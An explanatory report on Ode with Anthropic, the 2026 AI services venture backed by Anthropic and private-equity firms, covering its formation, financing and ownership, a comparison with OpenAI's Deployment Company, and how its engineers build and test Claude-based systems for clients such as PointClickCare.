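# Ode, the AI services company founded by Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman &amp; Friedman and Goldman Sachs

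## What the company is and how it was formed

Ode with Anthropic, usually called Ode, is a services company that sends engineers into other businesses to build software on Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. It is meant for mid-sized companies that want AI in their main operations but lack the staff to build it. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), the announcement of 4 May, gives community banks, mid-sized manufacturers and regional health systems as examples. Anthropic, Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Goldman Sachs founded the company, which had no public name until 15 July 2026.

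Anthropic develops Claude and gets roughly 80% of its revenue from business customers, according to Mint's *Anthropic and OpenAI race to embed engineers*. Blackstone is the world's largest manager of "alternative" investments, the industry's term for most investments other than publicly traded shares and bonds, and has more than $1.3 trillion under management. Hellman & Friedman is a private-equity firm that has made a limited number of large investments since 1984 and managed over $115 billion at the end of 2025. Goldman Sachs is a Wall Street bank, represented in this venture by its asset-management arm, which has over $625 billion in alternatives. The three firms gave these dollar figures in the release they issued jointly with Anthropic on 4 May.

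### The terms of the trade

A private-equity firm raises money from clients such as pension funds, uses it to buy companies, tries to make them more valuable and sells them, usually after some years. The companies its funds own, wholly or in part, are called its portfolio companies. They have their own managers, but the firm normally has seats on their boards and can recommend a supplier to all of them at once. This access to many companies is a large part of what the financial founders brought to Ode. In the joint release, the partners counted on a network of "hundreds of companies" and expected the first customers to include both portfolio companies and independent ones.

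Ode sends out forward-deployed engineers, who work inside a client's business, learn how it operates and write software to fit it. By contrast, a conventional software vendor sells much the same product to every customer, and a management consultant may leave behind a plan for somebody else to carry out. Palantir, an American data-analysis company, pioneered this use of engineers two decades ago, according to Mint, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, saw Palantir's model in the new company's structure. Anthropic gave the example of a group of medical practices, where the engineers would sit down with clinicians and IT staff to build tools for paperwork such as medical coding and insurers' prior authorisations.

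Engineers from Applied AI, the Anthropic group that helps customers build on Claude, work alongside Ode's own staff. This is why the partners' joint release called Ode a "standalone entity" with Anthropic resources "embedded directly within its team". Ode is a separate company, not a department of Anthropic, but the word "standalone" doesn't establish who controls it.

Large organisations tend to buy this kind of help from systems integrators, firms such as Accenture that install new technology and connect it to the client's existing systems. Anthropic runs the Claude Partner Network for integrators and consultancies that deploy Claude. Its members include Accenture, Deloitte and PwC. Anthropic said in its May announcement that integrators lead this work for the world's largest enterprises and that the new company would extend it to smaller businesses. Ode was also to join the network, and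 Lichtenberg thinks Ode puts Anthropic in direct competition with firms in that network.

It is unclear how firm that division is. The May announcements set no revenue or headcount threshold for a "mid-sized" company. By August, the technology news site TNW's *Anthropic’s enterprise venture has bought its second consultancy in four months* (2026) described Ode's customers as large companies.

### Talks in the spring of 2026

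The plan became public on 11 March, when The Information, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic was discussing a joint venture with Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman to sell Claude to private-equity firms' clients. Everything known about this stage comes from unnamed people. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Hopes to Sell Enterprise Tech to PE Firms’ Clients*, which relays the report, cites two of them on how Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department affected the talks. The department had cut ties with Anthropic the month before and designated it a supply-chain risk, after the company sought assurances that the military would not use its AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. One person said the dispute had disturbed the talks for a time. Another said some Blackstone executives thought it risky to announce a deal with Anthropic during the dispute because Blackstone's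 chief executive, Stephen Schwarzman, is close to President Trump.

On 17 March, Axios' *Private equity is partnering with Big AI* (2026) listed three firms in the talks: Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Permira, a London-based private-equity firm. The talks had started several months earlier, before the Pentagon dispute, probably around the turn of the year. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, was negotiating with other investors, including TPG and Bain Capital. A source told Axios that OpenAI would probably own most of its venture, with the investors as minority shareholders and first customers. Anthropic's might look more like a joint venture, though nobody had made a final decision.

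The Wall Street Journal reported further details on 6 April, including a target of about $1 billion. Two summaries of its report name different investors, though both lists may be partial. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Making $200 Million Bet on New Enterprise Arm* names Blackstone, General Atlantic and Hellman & Friedman as "among" the firms in talks, while TNW's *Anthropic in talks to invest $200m in private equity venture* (2026) lists Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman and Permira. When the partners announced the company four weeks later, General Atlantic was among the backers and Permira was not. The partners gave no reason in their releases. Permira may have declined, the others may have settled on terms it did not like, or the early reports may have overstated its part. The public evidence does not favour any of these explanations.

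### The announcement of 4 May

Anthropic published a post on its website and the joint release with the three financial founders on the same day. Both list five backers besides the founders: General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Apollo Global Management, GIC and Sequoia Capital. The partners call the whole group "alternative asset managers", though some of the institutions are quite different. GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves, and Sequoia is a venture-capital firm best known for investing in young technology companies.

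Both texts are specific about the intended customers, but they don't name the company or a chief executive, or state how much money the investors had promised. The figure of about $1.5 billion comes from the Journal's unnamed sources, as Lichtenberg noted that day.

The founders described the venture differently. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, said it would add capacity to deliver Claude, and called the integrators central to how Claude reaches large enterprises. Jon Gray, Blackstone's president, said his firm intended to build a large company that would serve businesses "in our portfolio and beyond". Patrick Healy, the chief executive of Hellman & Friedman, mentioned the near-term value to its portfolio companies before the new business's prospects. Marc Nachmann, who heads asset and wealth management at Goldman Sachs, described it primarily as an investment opportunity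 for Goldman's clients.

OpenAI's counterpart, the Deployment Company, also dates from May. It seems to have launched after Anthropic's announcement, because Lichtenberg, writing on 4 May, still described OpenAI as reportedly pursuing a similar deal. Mint gives the opposite order.

### Fractional AI and Blackstone's account of the origin

On 21 May, seventeen days after the announcement, the company said that it had bought Fractional AI, a San Francisco firm that builds AI systems for other companies. Chris Taylor, Eddie Siegel and Travis May founded the firm in 2024. Blackstone's *The AI-Native Enterprise Services Firm Backed by Anthropic* (2026), the release on the purchase, calls Fractional's team the "founding operational centerpiece" of the new company. That wording suggests that until then the venture had consisted mostly of its investors, their money and whatever engineers Anthropic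 could lend. The partners did not disclose the price. Fractional had been in a partnership with OpenAI for eleven months, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s New Consulting Venture Makes Its First Acquisition* (2026) cites people familiar with the terms who said that Fractional would end it.

Blackstone's explanation of why the company exists became more concrete with the purchase of Fractional. Gray had said on 4 May that a shortage of highly skilled firms to put AI into practice was one of the main things holding businesses back, and that the new company would add to their number. On 21 May Rodney Zemmel, who leads the Blackstone team that works with its portfolio companies on their operations, said Blackstone had studied for years where AI creates lasting value. It had concluded that this depends on execution, meaning how good the engineers are and whether they can change the way a business runs.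 Blackstone knew Fractional from the start-up's work across the Blackstone portfolio. TNW's *Anthropic and Blackstone bet the next fortune in AI is implementation* also reports that Blackstone came across Fractional while putting AI into companies it owned.

Hellman & Friedman also knew Fractional from its work with companies in the firm's portfolio. Tarim Wasim, a partner there, cited Fractional's success in those companies as the reason for choosing it. So two of Ode's founding firms had seen Fractional's work in companies they owned before they helped to buy it.

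It is weaker evidence for the wider claim that good suppliers are scarce. Neither Gray nor Zemmel named the other firms that Blackstone's companies had hired, or said how their work compared with Fractional's. Both were also promoting a business in which Blackstone had just invested. They describe one supplier that impressed two large owners, who judged that there were too few like it.

### The name, and the place of Goldman Sachs

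The company took its present name on 15 July, when Hellman & Friedman (2026) and the other partners introduced it as "Ode with Anthropic". They named Taylor chief executive and Siegel chief technology officer, the same posts as at Fractional, and said that Fractional's team and engineers from Anthropic formed the core of the business. TNW put the staff at about 100 engineers. It reported that Ode works "Claude-first", using Anthropic's models where they fit and competitors' models where they do not; in May the partners had mentioned only Claude.

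The list of founders had also changed. On 4 May Goldman Sachs was clearly one of them. The headline named it alongside Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman, and the release included a Goldman quotation and press contact. The 21 May release on Fractional named only the other three in its headline and listed Goldman among the backers. The July release also introduces the company with only those three, and lists Goldman alphabetically among the wider investors, between GIC and Leonard Green.

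Neither release explains this, and neither do the reports in TNW and Mint. Mint still named Goldman beside Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman in November. Goldman may have meant all along to put in money and let others run the business, because on the first day Gray and Healy talked about building a company, while Nachmann talked about an investment for clients. That is a guess from their wording. Goldman may equally have taken a smaller stake than it first planned, or the partners may simply have wanted a shorter headline.

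### Since the launch

Ode's first publicly named clients were software companies. According to TNW, Ode partnered with LogicGate, which sells risk and compliance software, in July and with PointClickCare, a health-care platform, on 13 August.

On 20 August Ode announced that it had bought a second consultancy, Casper Studios, which helps companies use Claude inside the software their staff already have. Hornstein, in *Anthropic’s Enterprise AI Venture Buys Consultancy*, called it the first acquisition since the July launch. Ode did not disclose the price. TNW pointed out that it also did not say how many people Casper employs or whether they would all join Ode.

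In October the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had agreed to set up another services company, in Europe, with the London private-equity firm Hg. The News International's *Anthropic partners with Hg to launch European AI consultancy* describes the plan as an independent business with hubs in London and Berlin, due to start by the end of 2026. It would place engineers in European companies and work with Hg's portfolio. The business would closely resemble Ode, but with Hg as the owner alongside Anthropic. It is not clear how the two companies would divide customers that operate on both sides of the Atlantic.

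By 11 November, The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* had reported that Ode wanted to earn more of its fees from the results its clients obtain. Few of its customers had such outcome-based pricing at the time. A French summary of the article, Le Fil IA's *Ode, la société d'Anthropic soutenue par des fonds de capital-investissement* (2026), reports that under 10% of clients pay performance fees and most pay a fixed price. Software wrote the summary and no person checked it before publication, so the figure may be unreliable.

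In the most recent count, from mid-November, Barron's estimated that Anthropic and OpenAI together had about 800 forward-deployed engineers, most of them hired within the past year. Neither company publishes a number, so Barron's, whose analysis Mint carried, used LinkedIn profiles and the firms the two companies had recently acquired. The total does not show how many of these engineers work for Ode.

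## Who put in the money and who owns it

Almost every published figure about Ode's financing comes from one article in the Wall Street Journal. On 3 May, the day before the partners announced the company, the Journal reported, citing unnamed people, that Anthropic was completing a joint venture of about $1.5 billion. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would each invest roughly $300 million, and Goldman Sachs around $150 million. Reuters repeated these sums in *Anthropic nears $1.5 billion AI joint venture with Wall Street firms* (2026) but said it could not immediately verify the report.

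Private Equity Wire's *Anthropic partners with Blackstone and other Wall Street firms*, The Next Web's *Anthropic and Wall Street are building a $1.5bn pipeline into private equity* and Small's (2026) *Anthropic Just Unveiled a $1.5 Billion AI Joint Venture* give the same four figures and credit the Journal. All three rely on the same unnamed sources, so they don't independently confirm the figures. Those sources spoke before anyone had announced a deal, and they described what investors expected to do. GIC (2026) posted the partners' announcement on its website, which confirms that the Singaporean fund took part but not how much it promised.

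The figure for General Atlantic is less certain. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reportedly Secures Over $4 Billion For New Joint Venture*, which is mainly about OpenAI's rival venture, puts General Atlantic's commitment at $150 million, the same as Goldman's. Private Equity Wire lists General Atlantic among the additional investors but gives no sum. The $150 million figure may have come from the Journal or the Financial Times, but neither is confirmed as the source.

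### Adding up the commitments

Three commitments of $300 million and two of $150 million add up to $1.2 billion. That leaves about $300 million for Leonard Green, Apollo, GIC and Sequoia, an average of about $75 million each, though their individual amounts are not public. If General Atlantic's $150 million is not counted as known, the remainder is about $450 million among five investors.

This subtraction uses round numbers, so the result may be imprecise. If the Journal's sources rounded each commitment to the nearest $50 million and the total to the nearest $100 million, the four smallest investors could have promised a combined total of about $125 million to $475 million.

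In early April the Journal reported a target of about $1 billion for the venture, with $200 million from Anthropic. By May both figures had risen by half, so Anthropic was still contributing a fifth of the money. The partners may have agreed on that fraction early and kept to it while they looked for more money, or it may be a coincidence of round numbers.

The partners did not say in their announcement which funds would pay, so it is unclear whose money some of this is. All four founders except Anthropic manage money for clients. Goldman presented the venture as an investment for its clients, so at least part of its $150 million probably belongs to them. Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman could have used client funds, their own capital or both.

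### Why $1.5 billion is not a valuation

Fortune (2026), citing the Journal, describes the $1.5 billion as committed capital, which is money that investors have promised to pay in. Companies and funds often collect it in instalments as they need it, so Ode may have received only part of it so far.

Some reports treat the $1.5 billion as the price of the company. SentiSense's *Blackstone, Anthropic, Hellman & Friedman Launch Ode with Anthropic AI*, a summary of the July launch, calls it both an investment in Ode and Ode's valuation. A valuation is different from an investment because it is the price of all of a company's shares, worked out from what investors pay for some of them. The "pre-money" valuation is what the parties agree the company is worth before the new money arrives, and the "post-money" valuation includes the new money. If the parties value a business at $1 billion and investors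 put in $500 million, the post-money valuation is $1.5 billion and the investors own a third.

Only the new money in Ode has been reported, which is $1.5 billion in commitments. If the partners counted only cash, the pre-money valuation would have been zero, which is possible for a new company, and the post-money valuation would have been $1.5 billion. But Anthropic was also bringing engineers, its name and early knowledge of its models. If the partners had valued those at $500 million, the same commitments would have given Ode a post-money valuation of $2 billion.

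### What Anthropic would own

The simplest assumption is that all nine investors bought the same class of share at the same price. Each investor's stake in Ode would then match its share of the total investment, so Anthropic would own 20% and the eight financial investors would together own 80%.

| Investor | Reported commitment | Where the figure comes from | Share of Ode on the simplest assumption |
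|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $300 million | the Journal, through Reuters | 20% |
| Blackstone | about $300 million | the Journal, through Reuters | 20% |
| Hellman & Friedman | about $300 million | the Journal, through Reuters | 20% |
| Goldman Sachs | about $150 million | the Journal, through Reuters | 10% |
| General Atlantic | about $150 million | Pulse 2.0 | 10% |
| Leonard Green, Apollo, GIC and Sequoia together | about $300 million | subtraction from $1.5 billion | 20% |

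No two investors in this table could outvote the rest. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman would have 60% if they acted together. This fits the joint-venture structure that Axios' source thought likely in March.

The real percentages are probably different. Start-ups normally set aside shares for their staff, and Ode has a strong reason to do so because it competes for scarce engineers. If the partners reserved a tenth of Ode's shares for employees, every investor's percentage would fall by a tenth, and Anthropic's would go from 20% to 18%.

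Acquisitions may have reduced Anthropic's stake again. Ode has not disclosed how it paid for Fractional AI and Casper Studios. Paying entirely in cash would have left the owners' percentages unchanged, while paying in new shares would have made the sellers part-owners and reduced everyone else's percentage. For example, if the sellers received a tenth of the enlarged company in new shares, Anthropic's stake would fall from 18% to 16.2%. Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, who founded Fractional and now run Ode, probably hold some shares.

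Anthropic's stake could also be larger than its share of the cash, because the partners may have given it additional shares for its engineers' time, its brand or its technology. If those shares were worth *x* million dollars at the price the others paid, and the reported cash sums are right, Anthropic would own (300 + *x*) / (1,500 + *x*) of the company. An extra $300 million of shares would bring it to a third, and an extra $900 million would bring it to half. Since $900 million is three times its reported cash investment, Anthropic would have a majority only if the other investors had put a high value on its non-cash contributions.

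### Ownership and control

Even an exact ownership percentage would not show who controls Ode, because companies can issue shares with different rights. Some shares carry more votes than others, and some carry none. Preferred shares usually entitle their holders to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything.

Anthropic's own shares are an extreme case of separating votes from profits. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a single Class F share that belongs to a company set up by its co-founders. That share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters and no claim on profits. Class N shares, which are mainly for Anthropic's business partners, have a full claim on profits and generally no votes. These terms don't apply to Ode, but they show that Anthropic is used to such arrangements.

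The main investors in a joint venture often settle control by contract, agreeing how many directors each may appoint and which decisions, such as selling the company or changing its chief executive, need everyone's consent. Under such an agreement, Anthropic could own a fifth of Ode and still be able to block its most important decisions, or it could have one director and little formal power. The partners' May release does not give Ode's share classes, board seats or veto rights.

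Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Blackstone, GIC and Sequoia have invested in Anthropic, so these financial investors in Ode also have an indirect interest in the company through Anthropic.

### What Anthropic's prospectus can settle

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November, two days before its shares began trading. The amendment's cover describes Anthropic's own shares and their voting rights, so it does not show how much of Ode Anthropic owns or on what terms.

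Such a stake would normally appear in the notes to the accounts if it were large enough to matter to investors. The accounting treatment would also help show whether the investor controls the company. Under American rules, a company that controls another must consolidate it, adding all of the other's revenue and costs to its own. A company with significant influence but no control uses the equity method and records only its share of the other's profit or loss. The rules presume significant influence from 20% of the votes, the share Anthropic would hold under the simplest assumption. Below that level, a company usually records its shares as a plain investment unless it has other signs of influence, such as a board seat.

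The sums would be small for Anthropic, so it might not have needed to report Ode separately. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* gives Anthropic's cash on 30 June as $112.4 billion, and $300 million is less than 0.3% of that. If Anthropic used the equity method and Ode lost $100 million in a year, Anthropic would record a loss of $20 million, compared with its own operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026.

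A prospectus might also describe Ode in its section on related-party transactions, where a company must disclose significant dealings with its directors, its executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of its voting shares. Asianet Newsable reports that Amazon and Alphabet were the only significant shareholders Anthropic named, and that it did not individually name investors with less than 5%. Blackstone, GIC and Sequoia therefore seem to fall below the threshold. If so, their part in Ode would not by itself oblige Anthropic to describe the venture in that section. Anthropic's stake in Ode, its class of shares and its board seats are unconfirmed.

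### How OpenAI financed its rival

More is known about the money behind OpenAI's Deployment Company, although much of the information also comes from unnamed sources. Bloomberg's *OpenAI in Talks for $10 Billion Joint Venture With PE Firms* (2026), published on 16 March, describes a plan for private-equity investors to commit about $4 billion at a pre-money valuation of roughly $10 billion. Those figures had hardly changed when OpenAI announced the company on 11 May, a week after Anthropic's announcement. Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026) gives the post-money valuation, which is the sum of the two figures.

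The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), which represented the investors Advent and Bain, says that OpenAI has 19 partners in the Deployment Company and that the initial investment is more than $4 billion. It says the company will use the money to expand and buy other firms. The partners include consultancies and systems integrators as well as investment firms. Axios names Bain & Company and Capgemini among them.

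Goldman Sachs is the only institution that backs both Ode and OpenAI's competing venture, according to Axios. This may also explain why one press release presented Goldman as a founder of Ode and a later one listed it only as a backer. OpenAI announced its venture between the two releases, and Goldman or the other founders may not have wanted a bank that had just invested in the main competitor to appear as a founder of Ode. No source has connected the change to OpenAI's announcement.

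OpenAI kept control of its venture. At the reported price, the investors' $4 billion buys about 29% of the $14 billion company, and OpenAI would own most of the rest. The Decoder's *OpenAI raises over $4 billion for new enterprise deployment venture* cites the Financial Times as reporting that OpenAI also has super-voting shares, which carry more votes than ordinary ones. These could keep it in control even if it later sold much of its holding.

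OpenAI was reportedly putting an initial $500 million into its own venture, with an option to add up to $1.5 billion. That was perhaps an eighth of the venture's initial cash, and OpenAI received around 70% of the ownership. Anthropic provided a fifth of Ode's cash and, on the simplest assumption, received a fifth of Ode. If both sets of reports are right, the other investors in OpenAI's venture agreed to pay a great deal for OpenAI's non-cash contribution, while Ode's other investors paid little or nothing for Anthropic's.

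### The guaranteed return

Axios reports that OpenAI's investors have a guaranteed minimum return of 17.5% and a cap on their profits. These terms may explain why they accepted that price. Neither term appeared in OpenAI's announcement. Axios does not specify a period for the return, but The Decoder, citing the Financial Times, calls it annual, and The Next Web's *OpenAI closes The Deployment Company* (2026) describes it as annual over five years.

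It is not established whether the return compounds, and the difference is large. If each year's return earns a return of its own, $4 billion grows to:

$4 billion × 1.175⁵ ≈ $9.0 billion

If the 17.5% annual return doesn't compound, the investors would earn $700 million a year and have $7.5 billion after five years, including their original $4 billion. The guarantee may cover less than the full $4 billion, because the Financial Times described it as a guarantee for the private-equity investors, and the consultancies may have invested on other terms.

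These terms make the $10 billion valuation hard to compare with an ordinary one. Investors with a guaranteed profit have less reason to push for a low price than those whose shares could lose value. Without the guarantee, the same investors would probably have paid less for the same percentage of the Deployment Company, so the $10 billion figure likely overstates what they thought the business was worth.

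A 17.5% guarantee is also expensive for whoever has to honour it. As a rough comparison, the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the yield on Anthropic's junior debt, which is repaid only after other lenders have been paid, at around 8.5% in the autumn. Anthropic is a different company and the figure dates from several months later, but a borrower that could raise money at anything like that rate would have little reason to promise 17.5%.

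One possibility is that the investors doubted whether the guarantee would be honoured. Another is that OpenAI wanted more than money from them. The Next Web argues that it wanted the private-equity firms' portfolio companies as a captive sales channel, and Pulse 2.0 likewise thinks OpenAI brought the institutions in to distribute its technology as well as to provide capital. The choice of partners supports this, since many of the 19 own or advise businesses that might buy from OpenAI. Anthropic's investors can also give it access to such businesses, but there is no report that Anthropic promised them a minimum return in exchange.

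### Who loses if the business fails

If Ode's investors hold ordinary shares, they would share any loss in proportion to what they paid. Suppose they have paid in the full $1.5 billion and Ode closes with $300 million left after paying its debts. Each investor would recover 20 cents on the dollar. Anthropic would get back $60 million and lose $240 million, and the financial investors together would get back $240 million and lose $960 million.

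If the eight financial investors held preferred shares that gave them the right to recover their $1.2 billion first, they would take the whole $300 million and Anthropic would lose its entire investment. Nobody has confirmed that Ode's shares are ordinary, so either division is possible. If nothing were left, Anthropic would lose $300 million and the others $1.2 billion, whatever class of shares they held. Investors who had not yet paid in everything they promised would lose correspondingly less.

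For the Deployment Company, the answer depends on who backs the guarantee, which is not publicly clear. Suppose the company fails after five years with $1 billion left, and all $4 billion is guaranteed. If OpenAI has promised the return, it must pay the difference between that $1 billion and the $7.5 billion or $9.0 billion due to the investors. That would cost OpenAI $6.5 billion to $8 billion, and it would also lose its own investment in the venture. The investors would make a good profit even though the company failed, if OpenAI could pay.

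If only the Deployment Company owes the return, the guarantee is worth much less, because if the company runs short of money, the investors only have the right to be paid before OpenAI. They would get the remaining $1 billion and still lose $3 billion.

The guarantee could matter even if the Deployment Company did fairly well. If the company doubled in value over five years, to $28 billion, the investors' 29% would be worth $8 billion. A compounding guarantee would entitle them to about $9 billion, and the extra $1 billion would come out of OpenAI's share. If the company did far better, the cap would limit the investors' gains and OpenAI would keep the rest. If Ode's investors have ordinary shares, their gains would not be capped. They would get four-fifths of any gain and Anthropic would get one-fifth, before counting any shares for staff or for the sellers of the firms Ode has bought.

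## What the engineers do inside a client company

Ode has not published its working method, but Anthropic outlined the start and end of a typical project in its May announcement. A small team works out with the customer where Claude could help most. Ode's engineers and Anthropic's Applied AI staff then build a system for that purpose and support it over the long term. The steps in between are probably similar to how other engineers build software on language models.

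Anthropic illustrates those steps with a hypothetical group of medical practices. It names no client and reports no results.

### Choosing a process and building the system

Anthropic says that clinicians in such a group spend hours each day on documentation, medical coding, prior authorisations and compliance reviews. Documentation is the written record of each visit, and medical coding turns it into the standard diagnosis and treatment codes that insurers need before they pay. Some treatments need prior authorisation, which means the insurer must agree to cover them in advance, and the practice has to send evidence that the patient needs the treatment.

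The engineers first find out which tasks take up employees' time. Some of what they need to learn isn't written down. For instance, a receptionist may know that a certain insurer rejects any form without a direct phone number. *Financial Express*'s "What is Ode with Anthropic?" lists undocumented workflows, along with fragmented data and integration problems, among the reasons companies have been slow to adopt AI.

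The team then chooses which process to work on first. Prior authorisation is a good candidate because it takes a lot of staff time and produces a form that a person can check. Documentation may take even more time, but staff prepare the codes and the authorisation request from the visit note, so a mistake in the note can spread to both. Better notes also help these later steps. In Healthcare Innovation's *PointClickCare’s David Pessis on Bringing AI to Long-Term Care*, Pessis says his company's billing tool has better data to work from when software captures a whole session.

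For authorisations, the engineers might build a system that takes a doctor's order, looks up the insurer's conditions, searches the patient's record for evidence and drafts the request. Claude would do the reading and drafting, while conventional code would handle the steps that must work the same way every time, such as opening the right patient's file. If the insurer pays for a back scan only after six weeks of physiotherapy and the record mentions none, the system should leave that part of the form blank and alert a member of staff.

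### Testing it on real cases

Language models can produce false statements that sound as plausible as true ones, so a few successful demonstrations prove little. The usual method is to collect several hundred past cases, including difficult ones, and have experienced staff decide what a correct answer looks like for each. The engineers run the system on these cases and count the errors. They keep some cases aside until the end, because the system may do well only on the examples they used to build it.

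The practice would want a much lower limit for invented facts than for missed ones. If the system overlooks a test result in the patient's record, the insurer may ask for more evidence, which delays treatment, but if it invents a result, the insurer may approve a treatment on false grounds.

A system that invents no facts in testing may still do so in use. If it invents a fact in 1% of the requests it drafts, it has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of drafting 300 without inventing any. By the usual statistical standard, a clean test of 300 drafts therefore rules out only rates above about 1%. A group that files 2,000 requests a month could still have as many as 20 with an invented fact, so staff have good reason to keep checking drafts after the system is in use.

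Anthropic has published a case study of this kind of testing at Elation Health, a medical-software company that is not known to be an Ode client. Elation tried Claude on real primary-care workflows and set performance targets before choosing it. Its clinicians wanted every statement in a summary to cite the patient's chart so they could check it at a glance.

A system can pass tests of its answers, which engineers call "evals", and still be a poor investment. If staff have to reread the whole record to check each draft, accurate drafts may save them very little time. Ode's leaders, Chris Taylor and Eddie Siegel, discussed evals, revenue and efficiency on TechCrunch's Equity podcast.

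### Connecting, handing over and maintaining it

Connecting the system to the group's existing software can take longer than building it. A group with many sites may keep its records in several systems, some of them old, and insurers may want requests through a website or by fax. The engineers need secure access to all of these. Anthropic says the tools should fit the workflows staff already use, so a nurse would ideally find Claude's draft in the usual task list rather than in a separate application.

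The first users would probably be staff at one or two sites, who would check every draft before sending it. Their corrections would show the engineers what to fix before the other sites start.

The system also needs maintenance after that, because Anthropic regularly releases new models, which can respond differently to the same instructions, and insurers change their forms and conditions. After each change, the engineers should run the original tests again. The partners said in their joint release that the company would "design, build, and maintain" AI systems, but it isn't clear whether the basic price includes maintenance. Le Fil IA's machine-written summary describes the usual fee as covering development and launch.

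### Authorisations in senior care

Ode's project with PointClickCare is the closest public equivalent to Anthropic's medical example. Many nursing homes and other long-term care providers use PointClickCare's software. These providers need authorisations when a patient moves from hospital to a nursing facility, and insurers review the case again during the stay. Pessis told Healthcare Innovation that "manual work, faxes, and phone calls" pile up at these points.

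Ode with Anthropic and PointClickCare announced on 13 August that they had begun building AI systems for authorisation work. The systems would run inside PointClickCare's platform. The companies did not give a launch date or price, or say which parts of an authorisation the systems would handle.

A tool inside the platform could reach far more patients than one built for a single group of practices. PointClickCare says more than 30,000 care providers and every major US health plan rely on it. The partners spoke of reducing paperwork for clinicians and care teams, which suggests the systems will help care providers prepare their requests. Since PointClickCare also serves insurers, the same technology could help them judge requests, a use the partners neither announced nor ruled out. Errors in judging requests would be more serious, because they could lead an insurer to refuse care that a patient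 needs.

The partners said they were building the systems within PointClickCare's HIPAA-compliant architecture. HIPAA is the American law that limits how health-care organisations and their suppliers may use and share patients' information. Software can comply with HIPAA and still give wrong answers. The partners didn't explain whether patient records would pass through Anthropic's servers, or how long anyone would keep them.

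The partners also said the AI would support clinical judgement without replacing it, and PointClickCare calls its approach "clinician-in-the-loop". They promised to preserve human oversight "where it matters most", which could mean that a clinician approves every request or only the unusual ones. A clinician who approves hundreds of drafts a day may stop reading them closely, while one who sees only the unusual cases will miss errors in those that look routine. Taylor said the systems would include "observability", meaning they record what they do in each case so that engineers can trace a mistake.

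By early December, neither company had published any results, such as how long an authorisation takes, the error rate or the hours staff save.

### Other clients and their results

In July, Ode and LogicGate said they would speed up the way LogicGate's customers build and update their compliance programmes. According to Le Fil IA, Ode built an agent that cuts the time needed to set up a new customer from 120 days to 90 or less. An agent is software that carries out a task in many steps by itself. The figure would be more convincing if LogicGate said how many customers it had set up this way and whether they were as complicated as earlier ones.

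This may be the agent that LogicGate (2026) introduced in April as Config Newton. Config Newton also sets up compliance programmes, and LogicGate planned to release it to customers late in 2026. Le Fil IA reports that the agent Ode built was due for public launch at the end of November. The link is a guess, because LogicGate did not mention Ode or Fractional AI in April, though Taylor said in July that his team had worked with LogicGate "for a while". A person has to review and approve Config Newton's plan before it can put an application on LogicGate's platform.

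The other figure concerns Sphera, whose software tracks safety and environmental risks. Millward (2026), in *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*, cites a statement from Ode that the work reduced "bottlenecks from time-intensive operational tasks" by 70%. It is hard to know whether this refers to the hours staff worked, the time customers waited or the number of delayed jobs, which would have very different values for Sphera.

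Ode has also named two accounting firms as clients. Citrin Cooperman hired Ode in August for work on tax, accounting and advisory services, and expected the first tools to be useful "in the coming months" (Citrin Cooperman, 2026). The client is the group's advisory company; a separate licensed firm under the same brand does the audits. Citrin Cooperman also keeps Ode's accounts. ChannelLife reports that Baker Tilly's project includes assurance, in which a firm vouches for a client's information. People with no dealings with Baker Tilly or Ode rely on that work, so mistakes could affect them.

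These five named clients are all software or professional-services companies. None is a community bank, a manufacturer or a regional health system, the examples Anthropic gave in May. Le Fil IA puts the total number of clients at several dozen, so Ode may have some of these without naming them. About half are in the investors' portfolios, including at least six in Blackstone's, and about half are in software and business services.

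### Who does the work

Most of Ode's original engineers came from Fractional AI. SiliconANGLE's *New Anthropic-, Blackstone-backed AI services firm acquires Fractional AI* (2026) reports that Fractional AI's three founders had worked together at LiveRamp, a company that connects businesses' customer data. Ode with Anthropic (2026) said at its launch that most of the team had advanced degrees and at least ten years of experience in engineering and AI. TNW reports that more than half of the engineers had founded start-ups. Ode prefers such generalists to AI researchers, which makes sense when an engineer may spend the morning with nurses and the afternoon on an old database.

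Some press reports name Anthropic as Fractional's buyer, but the partners' own releases, SiliconANGLE and Bloomberg all name the new services company. The mistake is understandable, because the company had no name in May and reporters often treat Ode as part of Anthropic. Enterprise DNA's *Ode Launches*, for example, calls it "Anthropic's $1.5B Enterprise AI Firm". If Anthropic had been the buyer, it would have paid the whole price and Fractional's engineers would have joined Anthropic. Instead, all of the services company's investors shared the cost. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Ode with Anthropic on Acquisition of Casper Studios* (2026) confirms that the law firm represented Ode in the later purchase of Casper Studios.

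Neither Fractional nor OpenAI has explained what happened to any systems Fractional had built on OpenAI's models before their partnership ended. Ode could have kept them running, since it doesn't restrict its engineers to Claude.

TNW reported in July that Ode had about 100 engineers. In late August, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report of a senior engineering team of roughly 160. Ode may have hired quickly over the summer, or the Journal may have included engineers on loan from Anthropic. Ode also bought Casper, but Casper had only about a dozen technical consultants, according to The State of AI, too few to explain the difference. If 160 engineers served 40 clients at once, each client would have a team of four on average. That would fit the small teams Ode describes and a Blackstone executive's comparison of Ode's engineers to special forces rather than an army.

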